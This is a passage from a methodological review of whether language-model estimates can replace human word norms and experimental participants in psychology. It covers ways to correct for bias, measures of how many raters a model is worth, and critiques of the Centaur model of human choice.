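Clark and colleagues point out that predicting such differences requires information about the rest of the sentence, but they do not report testing their prompted or fine-tuned estimates on them. Two of their results are weak evidence that context plays a part. First, the tuned GPT-4o mini was accurate even for words that were not in its training sentences, so it had not simply memorised an average time for each word, although it could still have relied on length and frequency. Second, it beat a regression on GloVe embeddings, which are the same for a word in every sentence. But GloVe is designed to capture meaning and may represent word length poorly, so a model could beat that regression without using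 context. A tougher benchmark would be a regression that combines length, frequency and the word's average reading time in other texts.

Oh and Schuler's main regressions came closer to the strict test for surprisal. They included a random intercept for each distinct word, which absorbs much of the difference between words that are generally read quickly and those that are generally read slowly. Surprisal still improved the fit, and the smaller models still did better. However, random intercepts are conservative by design, so they leave some of the differences between words for surprisal to explain.

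Garden-path experiments compare reading times for the same word in different contexts. In "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", readers slow down at *is*, where their first interpretation fails. A comma after *drinks* prevents the mistake, so any difference in reading time at *is* must come from the context. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that surprisal from ordinary models predicts a slowdown in such sentences but greatly underestimates it.

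The researchers then fine-tuned the models on garden-path sentences. Surprisal from the tuned models came much closer to the human slowdowns on held-out sentences, and it also predicted ordinary reading better, in every dataset and at every model size. The models became somewhat worse at predicting text and judging grammar. Unlike the models Clark and colleagues fine-tuned, these still produce a probability for each word, which researchers can interpret with surprisal theory.

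The within-word test for estimates in milliseconds would need no new experiment, since common words recur many times in the 36,120 words of OneStop. The main difficulty is noise, because differences between occurrences of one word are smaller than those between *tax* and *government*, and so less reliable. Even a perfect model would therefore have a lower correlation. Researchers could estimate the highest correlation to expect by splitting readers into two groups and correlating the groups' within-word differences. They should also hold out whole articles. Clark and colleagues held out sentences, so the model may have trained on other sentences from the same article, with the same names and topics.

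## Deciding whether estimates can replace human values in a study

The same estimates can be good enough for one study and misleading in another, because studies differ in the errors they can tolerate.

An experimenter who wants two sets of 40 words with the same average concreteness needs the estimates' errors to cancel out within each set. Suppose the estimates correlate with human norms at .9 and the norms have a standard deviation of 1 point. After a linear conversion to the norms' scale, the estimate for a single word is typically off by √(1 − .9²) = .44 points, but the difference between the two sets' averages is off by only about .44 × √(2/40) = .10 points.

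This works only if the model errs in the same way on both sets. In the German study, GPT-4o mini greatly underestimated the familiarity of taboo words. If an experimenter matched taboo and neutral words on those estimates, the taboo words would be more familiar to readers than the neutral ones, and adding more words would not remove the difference. The experimenter can use estimates to search thousands of candidates, then check for this problem by collecting human ratings for the final 80. If 12 people rate each word, that is 960 ratings, or about an hour's work in total.

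Someone who looks up a single word in a table gets the full error of .44, but the alternative is often no value. Conde and colleagues reached correlations above .85 for German concreteness and see little sense in asking people to rate the more than one million German words that still lack ratings. That seems reasonable if the table keeps estimates and human norms in separate columns.

Estimates are riskiest when used to test a hypothesis, because errors related to the hypothesis can hide a real effect or create a false one, even when the estimates correlate very highly with human norms.

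### How many people is a model worth?

A correlation of .8 doesn't tell a researcher how many raters the model could save. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, proposes a more practical measure, the number needed to beat (NNB). This is how many people's averaged ratings it takes to match the published norms better than the model does. He calculated it for GPT-4 as follows:

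1. He divided the items into lists of about 50 to 84 and recruited new people, aiming for about ten per list. He excluded those who failed an attention check or whose ratings correlated with the norms below .1.
2. For each list, he correlated GPT-4's estimates with the published norms.
3. He drew random groups of one person, two people, three people and so on, averaged each group's ratings, and correlated the averages with the same norms.
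4. The NNB is the smallest group size at which the human correlation is significantly higher than GPT-4's.

| Attribute | GPT-4's correlation | Average person's correlation | NNB (Spearman) | NNB (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | .80 | .67 | 3 | 3 |
| Relatedness of two uses of a word | .80 | .78 | 2 | 1 |
| Valence | .75 | .55 | 11 | no group did better |
| Iconicity | .60 | .37 | 5 or 8 | 7 |

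The two numbers for iconicity come from testing the ratio of the correlations (5) and the difference between them (8).

The reliability formulas offer a rough check on these results. If the average person correlates with the norms at c₁, the model correlates with them at c, and the norms have a reliability of R, the number of people who would equal the model is

k = c²(R − c₁²) / (c₁²(R − c²))

If the new raters agreed with each other about as much as the original ones did, R is about .97 for concreteness. Then

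k = .64 × (.97 − .45) / (.45 × (.97 − .64)) = 2.2

so it takes three people to beat GPT-4, as Trott found. The same calculation gives 2 for relatedness and 5 for iconicity, but only 4 for valence, where he found 11. After exclusions he had 142 valence raters for 17 lists, or about eight per list, so the result for groups of 11 comes from the few lists that had enough people. Trott says that differences between lists also made the human correlations rise unevenly with group size. The valence result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is worth ten people.

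An NNB of 3 is also a low standard for a replacement. Three concreteness raters would have a reliability of about .72, while published norms usually average ratings from ten or more people. Prompting the model three times does not make its estimates as good as nine people's ratings, because it tends to repeat its errors.

The NNB does have the advantage of comparing people and the model with the same norms. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI judges, shows how using different standards can exaggerate a model's lead. GPT-4's agreement with pooled human ratings was .63, while individual raters' agreement with each other was only .40. But when the researchers compared one person with the pooled ratings of the others, agreement rose to .57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

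Trott warns against applying an NNB from one task to another, or from English to another language. It is also unclear how much the NNB varies between sets of words within one task. A researcher who needs an NNB should estimate it from a small sample of people and items in the planned study.

### Results with newer models

Later results from other tasks don't suggest that models newer than GPT-4 are worth hundreds of people. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports nearly the same measure, called "rater equivalence". GPT-5 correlated with the group average more strongly than 29 of 36 individual raters did, but it was worth only about two people. Averaging several models helped much less than adding people, perhaps because models make similar mistakes.

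*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures how many randomly chosen people would have to be surveyed to estimate a population's answers as accurately as a model does. On older surveys, the number was 23 for Claude Fable 5.2, 21 for GPT-6 Astra, and 6 to 8 for five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It was 10 for reusing another population's real answers to the same question.

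On 21 questions from the well-known General Social Survey, however, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. The model may have memorised the published results. An NNB based on famous word norms could be too high for the same reason. Trott's iconicity result is less likely to have this problem, because those norms came out after the stated end date of GPT-4's training data.

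### Averaging people and the model

A researcher who has both human ratings and estimates can combine them. Trott tested two "centaur" methods. Suppose that four people give a word an average of 6 and the model gives it 4:

- The first method averages the model's estimate with the human average: (6 + 4) / 2 = 5.
- The second counts the model as one more participant: (4 × 6 + 4) / 5 = 5.6.

For concreteness, both methods matched the norms better than people alone with fewer than six people. For relatedness, the limit was four people. In larger groups, the first method became less effective because it still gave the model half the weight. For iconicity, both methods beat people alone up to about ten people. The first method was better in small groups, but with 15 people it did worse than the second method or people alone. For valence, both methods consistently beat people alone.

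Trott therefore recommends the first method when the NNB is high and the second when it is low. With k people in the sample, the first method gives the model as much weight as all k people together, and the second gives it as much as one person. If a model is worth m people and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the best weight for it is about m / (m + k), which usually lies between these two. For a model worth about two people and a sample of six, the best weight would be about a quarter. The model's estimates should first go through a straight-line conversion, because a narrow or shifted scale would distort the average.

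Trott also compared costs, assuming that each human rating takes five seconds at $12 an hour, or 1.7 cents. He reports that collecting enough human ratings to beat GPT-4 costs almost ten times as much as using GPT-4 for concreteness, and over 30 times as much for valence. These ratios are rough, because they would be far higher at the token prices in the article, but about 5 and 18 at the one cent per estimate he paid in his other 2024 study. He also paid raters more than he assumed, at $3 for about 50 concreteness ratings, or 6 cents each. Estimates are now so cheap that the main expense is usually the human data for checking them.

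### Rerunning an analysis with estimates

The NNB measures how close estimates are to human norms, but researchers often want to know whether the estimates would lead to the same conclusions. In a substitution analysis, they replace the human norms in an analysis with estimates for the same items and keep everything else the same. If a coefficient changes sign, the estimates would support the opposite conclusion. A change in size is less serious, but it matters if the study is about how strong an effect is.

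Trott reran a regression that Winter and colleagues had used to predict the iconicity of English words, using GPT-4's estimates in place of human values. No coefficient changed sign, but those for three of the eight predictors changed significantly in size: word frequency, age of acquisition and sensory experience. A researcher using the estimates would still have concluded that iconic words tend to be learned early, but would have misjudged the strength of the relation.

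The changes were more widespread for ratings of how related two uses of a word are. Four of five coefficients changed significantly in size, and all the effects were larger with human ratings. One of the four coefficients was for whether the word has the same sense in both sentences, which affected human ratings more than GPT-4's.

To test whether two coefficients differ, Trott divides the difference between them by its standard error:

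z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

In a third analysis, he predicted human relatedness ratings from how much two uses of a word differ in their sensory and movement ratings. The coefficient for this distance was −2.36 with GPT-4's estimates (standard error .341) and −3.42 with human norms (standard error .483). Then

|z| = 1.06 / √(.116 + .233) = 1.06 / .591 = 1.8

which falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 (p = .07). The article prints a minus sign between the squared standard errors. This must be a misprint, since it would mean taking the square root of a negative number here.

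A non-significant result is not strong evidence that the estimates can replace the norms. The formula assumes that the two coefficients come from independent samples, but here they come from the same sentence pairs. If their errors are positively correlated, the real standard error of the difference is smaller than the formula gives. With a correlation of .5, for example, |z| would be about 2.5. A better test is to draw many random samples of the items, run both regressions on each sample, and see how much the difference between the coefficients varies.

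The coefficients may also differ partly because the distances are more spread out in one set of ratings than in the other. The two regressions explained almost the same share of the variation in relatedness (R² of .718 and .719), so GPT-4's distances predicted relatedness about as well as the human ones. Standardising both sets of distances before running the regressions would make the coefficients easier to compare.

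Substitution analysis requires human norms for all the items, so it can only show whether estimates would have worked in a study that didn't need estimates. The result may not hold for a new question. No regression coefficient changed sign in Trott's tests, but the correlation between arousal and valence did when he used GPT-4's estimates.

### Small errors can hide an effect

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether verbs are more exciting than nouns on a scale from 1 to 9.

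| | Human norms | Average | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nouns | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4.0 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Four verbs | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 | 4.5 |

The estimates correlate with the norms at .98, no estimate is off by more than half a point, and the average error is zero. But people rate the verbs a full point higher than the other words, and the estimates show no difference. If the study used 8,000 words and the errors followed the same pattern, the estimates would still show no difference, but with much more statistical confidence.

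Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the general formula. If a regression predicts human values from a single variable Z, replacing those values with estimates changes the coefficient by

bias = Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

where the error is the estimate minus the human value. In the example, Z is 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs. The error falls from +.5 to −.5, so the bias is −1, which exactly cancels the real effect of 1. The correlation between estimates and norms does not appear in the formula.

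Hullman and colleagues also describe a simulation in which a model sorted items into two categories with 90% accuracy. A regression that used these labels as if people had provided them gave a coefficient that was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Estimates can also bias results when used as control variables. If a researcher controls for estimated age of acquisition, the regression removes only the part of the age-of-acquisition effect that the estimates capture. Another predictor related to age of acquisition, such as word frequency, can then absorb some of the remaining effect and appear more important than it is.

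Collecting more estimates from a model does not correct its bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) points out that many simulated answers can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. For example, with 10,000 estimates and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for an average is only ±.02. If the model overestimates by .3 on average, that interval will almost certainly miss the human average.

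### Correcting many estimates with a few human values

Researchers can remove this kind of bias by measuring the model's errors on a random sample of items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this from older techniques in survey sampling. For an average, it works like this:

corrected average = average estimate for the unrated items − average error on the human-rated items

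Suppose a researcher wants the average concreteness of a very long word list. People rate 200 randomly chosen words, and the model gives estimates for those and for 10,000 others. For the 200 words, the estimates average 3.5 and the human ratings 3.2, so the model overestimates by .3. If the estimates for the other 10,000 words average 3.4, the corrected average is 3.4 − .3 = 3.1.

With a poor model, this correction can be less precise than the human ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the estimates are:

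corrected average = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here ȳ is the average of the human values, f̄_N is the average estimate for the N unrated items, and f̄_n is the average estimate for the n human-rated ones. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight is

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N)·Var(f))

and with this weight the variance of the corrected average is

(σ²/n)·(1 − r²/(1 + n/N))

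where σ² is the variance of the human values and r is their correlation with the estimates. Human ratings alone would give σ²/n, so dividing n by the second bracket gives the number of human-rated words that would be equally precise. For 200 human-rated words and 10,000 estimates:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of human-rated words |
|---|---|
| .3 | about 220 |
| .5 | about 265 |
| .7 | about 385 |
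| .9 | about 970 |

More estimates would add little. Even with an unlimited number and a correlation of .9, the 200 human-rated words would be equivalent to only about 1,050. The weight given to the estimates matters most for poor models. At a correlation of .5, a weight of 1 would make the 200 human-rated words equivalent to only about 196, if estimates and human values have the same spread.

The method also works for regression coefficients. In the example with nouns and verbs, human ratings of a random sample of each would show that the model rates nouns half a point too high and verbs half a point too low. Correcting both averages restores the difference of one point. But the method corrects only averages, not the estimates for particular words, so it does not help fill gaps in a table.

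### When the correction is valid

The most important assumption is that the human-rated words are a random sample of the words the researcher wants to study. Existing norms often violate this assumption because they cover mostly common words. If the model overestimates the concreteness of common words by .3 and underestimates that of rare words by .3, a correction based on common words would worsen the results for rare words.

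Hullman and colleagues describe a related method, design-based supervised learning, in which the researcher can make some kinds of words more likely to be randomly selected, as long as the chances are known. If rare words were twice as likely to be chosen as common ones, each rare word's error would count half as much in the correction as a common word's. The researcher can therefore deliberately cover the whole scale, as Conde and colleagues recommend for small samples, without biasing the correction.

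The researcher must also produce all the estimates in the same way and correct them with human values that the model has not learned from. After fine-tuning, the model's errors will be smaller on the training words than on other words, so a correction based on the training words would be too small. The simplest solution is to use separate words for fine-tuning and correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a more efficient method, in which the researcher trains several versions of the model, each without part of the human data, and corrects each version with the part left out of its training. A correction based on published norms that the model has memorised would also be too small.

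Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only how the method performs across many samples. Any one sample of 200 words can still be unrepresentative by chance, so the result needs a confidence interval.

### Gains in practice

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this approach to studies of people. It treats human answers as the standard and model predictions as "potentially informative observations", and provides a way to calculate how to divide a budget between the two.

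Adding model predictions to human data has brought only small gains so far. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas helped no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have. By the formula for averages, that gain corresponds to a correlation of only about .35 between predicted and human decisions. In two large social surveys, another team gained up to 14%. Word norms are more promising because an average over many people is easier to predict than one person's decision, and correlations of .8 or more are common.

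van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, provide free software for experiments. In their simulated example, a researcher has $5,000, and a human answer costs $5 and a prediction one cent. Spending everything on 1,000 people gives a standard error of .060. Testing 970 people and spending the remaining $150 on predictions lowers it to .043, as good as testing about 1,900 people. These gains depend on predictions that are much more accurate than those in the study of moral dilemmas, so a pilot study is essential.

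Hullman and colleagues reasonably object that a researcher who has collected enough human data to estimate the model's bias may already have enough to answer the research question. In the example with 200 words, the correction is worthwhile if the effect is too small to detect with 200 words but large enough to detect with 970. If 200 are enough, using human ratings alone is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

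Researchers can still use uncorrected estimates to choose which hypotheses to test, as long as they then test them with human data. But the estimates may be a poor guide to small effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of simulated participants with 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

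### A decision procedure

1. Decide what the values are for and which errors would change the conclusion. For matched stimuli, these are errors that differ between conditions. For a regression, they are errors related to a predictor.
2. If the study needs only a hundred or so items, collect human ratings for all of them. Estimates can still help in choosing the items.
3. For a larger set, collect human values for a random sample of several hundred items, and keep this sample out of the prompt and any fine-tuning.
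4. If the estimates correlate with the human values below about .7, do not use them as replacements. They may still add some precision to a corrected average or regression.
5. Compare the model's average error between conditions, or plot the errors against each predictor. A clear difference or trend rules out uncorrected estimates, however high the correlation.
6. To fill gaps in a table, publish the estimates separately from the human norms and report their typical error. To test a hypothesis, use the human values alone if they are precise enough, and otherwise use them to correct the estimates.

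## What a matched average does not show about human subjects

Suppose half of a group of raters give *game* a 5 for concreteness and the other half give it a 2. The norm is 3.5, a rating that nobody chose. A model that answers 3 in half of its runs and 4 in the other half matches this norm exactly, but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the human ratings.

This matters when a researcher wants to study people rather than words. To find out whether older and younger readers rate a word differently, a study needs about

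n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

people per group, for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is half a point, the human spread implies about 140 people per group. A researcher who relied on the model's spread would recruit 16.

### Repeated runs of one model

One person's rating of one word has several parts:

rating = overall average + word + person + (person × word) + noise

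The "person" part is a general habit, such as choosing high numbers. The "person × word" part is someone's own view of a particular word. A norm averages over people, so it keeps only the first two parts. Repeated runs of a model with the same prompt differ only through random sampling, so a hundred runs give a precise estimate of that model's average answer but are not a sample of a hundred people.

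The random draws could still reproduce the differences between people. If 47% of people answer *sand* when they see *beach*, a model could give *sand* a probability of .47. Rodriguez and colleagues tested this by comparing the first answers of 100 people to 490 English words with the answers from 100 runs of each of three open-weight models. They also scored how typical the answers were, in standard deviations above the average typicality of human answers to the same word.

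| | Different answers per word | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral, temperature 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral, temperature 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, temperature 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, temperature 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Mistral's answers at temperature 2 are nearly as varied as people's, but largely because they include answers that few people give. Qwen is the largest of the three models, and its answers resemble those of one very typical person more than those of a group. Size may not be the reason, because the models also come from different companies with different training methods.

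Even a model that gave the right mix of answers for every word would not show how individuals answer across words. Someone who thinks of *game* as a sport may think of *match* in the same way, so a person's answers are related to each other. Separate calls to a model are independent, so they can't show whether people who rate one kind of word highly also rate another kind highly.

### Differences between models

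Using several models instead of one adds another source of variation. Kriegmair and Wulff examined whether models differ in how they rate particular words or only in how they use the scale. A model that rates every word a point too high has a response bias. If it rates only *nurse* and *soldier* unusually far apart on gender, the difference is specific to those words. The researchers collected 74.9 million estimates by having ten models each rate more than 100,000 words five times on up to 14 attributes. They then split the variation using nearly the same equation as above, with models in place of people.

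Stable differences over particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation, agreement between models about the words for 32.1%, and response bias and noise for the rest. To check that the 16.9% was not an artefact, the same analysis was run on data simulated without any such differences. It never attributed more than .033% of the variation to them.

The differences also formed a pattern, which Kriegmair and Wulff call "machine individuality". A model's deviations on one attribute were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from another model's, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. This could be partly because a model that takes an ambiguous word in an unusual sense will deviate on many attributes at once.

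These results do not make ten models equivalent to ten people. The study did not split up individual people's ratings in the same way, so it can't show whether models differ from each other as much as people do, or over the same words. The models' average correlations with human norms were only .48 to .67, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for comparing them with people.

### Whose average?

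Every norm comes from a particular group. Brysbaert's concreteness raters were US residents on Mechanical Turk, the Glasgow raters came from around one university, and the people Trott recruited to compare with GPT-4 were native English speakers in the US whose average age was in the mid to late thirties. A model that matches these groups' ratings may not match those of teenagers, pensioners or people who learned English at school.

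A good correlation with another group's norms would not settle the matter. Suppose that a model has learned only how group A sees words and correlates with that group's norms at .85. If the norms of groups A and B correlate at .90, its expected correlation with group B is

.85 × .90 = .77

which is above the minimum of about .7 that Conde and colleagues suggest, although the model has no information specific to group B.

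A stricter test is to ask the model about each group, subtract one set of estimates from the other, and correlate the result with the difference between the two groups' norms. This needs many raters, because differences are less reliable than the norms themselves:

reliability of the difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If two groups' norms have the same spread, each set has a reliability of R = .95, and the two sets correlate at r = .90, then the difference between them has a reliability of only .50. Even perfect estimates of that difference would therefore correlate with the measured difference at about .71.

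Changing the prompt does not reliably produce another group's answers. In the game experiment described below, GPT-4 reasoned less deeply when the instructions were in Chinese than when they were in English. The experiment had no Chinese-speaking players for comparison, so it cannot establish whether GPT-4 was imitating Chinese speakers. When the researchers gave the models the age, education, religion and other details of 143 real US participants, the models' answers became neither more varied nor more human-like.

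Fine-tuning is more promising, but it moves estimates towards those of the people who supplied the training data. Models trained on the Glasgow familiarity norms, for example, improved much more on those norms than on the MRC norms. Adapting models to what biology and physics students know helped Škrjanec and Demberg predict how those students read textbooks. The outlook is worse for languages with little written text, since familiarity estimates deteriorated even when Conde and colleagues moved a tuned model from English to Spanish, German and Dutch, which are all well documented. Researchers working on such a language, or on second-language readers, need ratings from the people they want to study.

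### Models as players in an economic game

Some researchers have used models as subjects in whole experiments, rather than only to estimate norms. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra.

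Asking for 20 is safe. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which pays 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each step down from 20 therefore reflects one more level of reasoning about the other player.

The team ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models available in early 2024 and compared the results with those of 108 people from the original experiment. People typically asked for 17. The more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, which spread its requests more widely than people did. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one, and larger models were not consistently closer to it.

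In one version of the game with changed rules, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People choose 19 more often in this version than in the original and reason less deeply overall. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. An average from the original game could not have revealed this difference, because it does not measure how people respond when the rules change.

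Gao and colleagues tried most of the usual ways to bring the models' choices closer to people's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning rarely helped. When the prompt contained examples, the models' choices clustered around those examples. Giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the original article to consult brought their choices closer to people's, but not close enough.

Only a fine-tuned GPT-4o produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one. It was trained on the choices and reasons published with the original experiment, so it was tested against the same people it had learned from. This shows that fine-tuning can reproduce a known distribution, but not that it can predict a new one.

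The models had done much better in earlier studies of a famous game that measures the same kind of reasoning. When asked to reproduce each game's instructions, they succeeded 75 to 100% of the time for the famous game but almost always failed for the shekel game. This suggests that memorised material helped in the earlier studies, although a model that can recite the instructions may not have memorised how people played. All eight models are now badly out of date. A newer model might do better, but Gao and colleagues warn that its training data may include material about the shekel game.

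An older dispute shows how much results can depend on the way models are tested. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical, ten times per sentence. The models often changed their answers and accepted many ungrammatical sentences, whereas people were much more accurate and consistent. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in 2024 that models agree closely with people when judged by the probabilities they assign to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These findings can both be true, since a model's answers and its probabilities often differ. The first is more relevant to someone who wants to use the answers as data. Averaging repeated runs would reduce the instability but not the bias towards answering "yes".

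### Centaur: a model trained on people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to simulate participants, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on text versions of 160 psychological experiments, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Most of the experiments involve learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. Unlike a table of norms, the training data preserve each person's sequence of choices.

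The researchers held out 10% of the participants. Centaur received each person's earlier choices and gave a probability for the next one. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better.

| | Score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | .44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models of particular tasks | .56 | 57% |
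| Llama without fine-tuning | .58 | 56% |

(The percentages are e raised to the power of minus the score.)

Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did better than they did on some experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets, where it scored .51 and the psychologists' model scored .61 (lower is better).

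Binz and colleagues also claim that Centaur captures the differences between people. In one learning task, some people plan ahead, some repeat what was rewarded, and others mix the two. When Centaur played by itself, its runs showed the same range. This is better evidence of human-like variation than any result from repeated word ratings, because the differences persisted over a sequence of choices. However, Centaur does not receive information such as a participant's age or personality, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the data come mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

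### What Centaur's critics tested

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a realistic sequence of choices. For example, a person might choose the left machine 54 times and then, because it has stopped paying, the right one 46 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule were used to generate the whole sequence, it would never switch machines.

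Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar gap in Centaur. In a task where the better machine became the worse one after 50 trials, Centaur adapted only weakly when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without fine-tuning adapted better, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. The study compared both with a simple learning model, not a group of people.

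The second task did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, along with similar average rewards (54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people). Centaur could earn similar rewards with a different pattern of choices, but the two claims about exploration are harder to reconcile. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people.

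Other critics tested what information Centaur uses. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered its input on the four tasks where it predicted people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer "J", or removed everything except the earlier choices. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the earlier choices.

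If Centaur can predict this well without instructions, its accuracy is not evidence that it understands them. Liu and Ding go further and conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues. The experiment does not establish this, because a person's earlier choices contain information about the next one, which a human observer could also use without knowing the rules. Centaur was also trained to predict what participants did, not to follow instructions.

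In Liu and Ding's own results, Centaur predicted choices significantly better with the full original text on every task. This contradicts the strongest version of the criticism, that Centaur needs only earlier choices. The evidence is also narrow. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) points out that this study and a similar one by Xie and Zhu each covered only four experiments.

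Another objection is that Centaur lacks human limits. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues report "wildly implausible behaviour" when they made simple changes to experiments or gave the model absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol, they found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

When Centaur came out, Binz defended it in general terms. He told The New York Times (2025) that it predicts human players better than artificial ones, as people do, and that this suggests it has picked up something important about human cognition. Its predictions were 64% correct for human players and 35% correct for artificial ones. But Centaur's training data contain a great deal of human behaviour, so it could have learned what people tend to do without working as they do. Its creators do not appear to have published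 a point-by-point reply to the later criticisms.

### Can models replace participants?

The case for replacement goes back to Dillion and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that models might stand in for participants in some studies. In a passage Trott quotes, they say models learn from so much human expression that they "can indirectly capture millions of human minds". The argument holds only if the training text reflects the relevant judgments, the model's answers recover the average of those judgments, and the study requires only an average.

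The second premise is the easiest to test. It holds fairly well for concreteness but badly for memorability. Trott's comparisons with small groups are also evidence against taking "millions" literally, since the averaged ratings of just a few people beat GPT-4 on most attributes he tested.

The original example, moral judgments, has the same weakness as the shekel game. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that models match people on 30 moral scenarios, then changed the wording slightly. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones. The four models, including Centaur, largely treated the two as equally moral. Matching people on the original scenarios therefore did not show that the models would respond to the details that matter to people.

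Harding and colleagues replied to Dillion's team in 2024 that human participants are indispensable. One version of this position holds that a claim about people needs observations of people as evidence, and that a model's answer is at best a prediction of such an observation. A correlation between model and human answers, however high, cannot refute that premise. The premise still allows researchers to use predictions, as long as they check them and label them as predictions.

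Lin's "Six fallacies" (2025) also objects to particular inferences, including treating a model as the average human and treating a match with human data as an explanation. The evidence bears directly on the first inference. Qwen's word associations do resemble those of one very typical person, but the models in the shekel game did not choose what people most often chose. The objection to the second inference is a point of logic, so better estimates would not affect it.

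Conde and colleagues argue, more practically, that estimates should supplement human data. They assume that researchers will always have some human values to check against, and that errors in the checked items are a fair guide to errors in the rest. Under these assumptions, a model used to fill gaps in a table needs to resemble participants only in the values it produces.

### Testing theories on data that models learned from people

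Suppose a psychologist believes that children learn words earlier if the words sound like what they mean. She asks a model to estimate the iconicity and age of acquisition of 5,000 words and finds the expected correlation. But the model's training data may include earlier norms that show this correlation and articles that describe it. If its estimates reflect those sources, she has rediscovered an old result without testing it again.

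The model might also exaggerate the relation, as GPT-4o did with babiness and age of acquisition. A theory tested on those estimates would have looked much better supported than it was.

Accurate predictions do not show that a model works as people do, either. An equation with only word frequency and length can account for about half of the variation in lexical decision times, although it includes no process for reading. Bowers and colleagues make this objection to Centaur, and Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would have to find that the same interventions change people's and the model's responses in the same way, including their mistakes. The tests with changed rules, reworded scenarios and reversed rewards are therefore more informative than another high correlation.

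Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without working the way the human mind does. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A simulator of participants could similarly help researchers find promising theories, provided they test those theories on people.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, tried this. The team includes three of Centaur's creators and one of its critics. They had an automated system develop theories of how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each, some more trustworthy than others. Over 25 rounds, language models designed experiments, Centaur supplied all the choices, and the system rewrote whichever theory had done worse. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten human experiments that the process had not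 used.

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical error in the predicted share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best theory found with Centaur | .021 | 14 percentage points |
| Second theory found with Centaur | .034 | 18 |
| Follow the most trustworthy rating that differs | .110 | 33 |
| Count which product wins on more ratings | .161 | 40 |
| Two theories found with human participants | .018 | 13 |

Testing the theories on human data avoids the circularity, because a theory that described only Centaur's quirks should have failed on that data. The theories found with people had an advantage, because the system had developed them from these same ten experiments.

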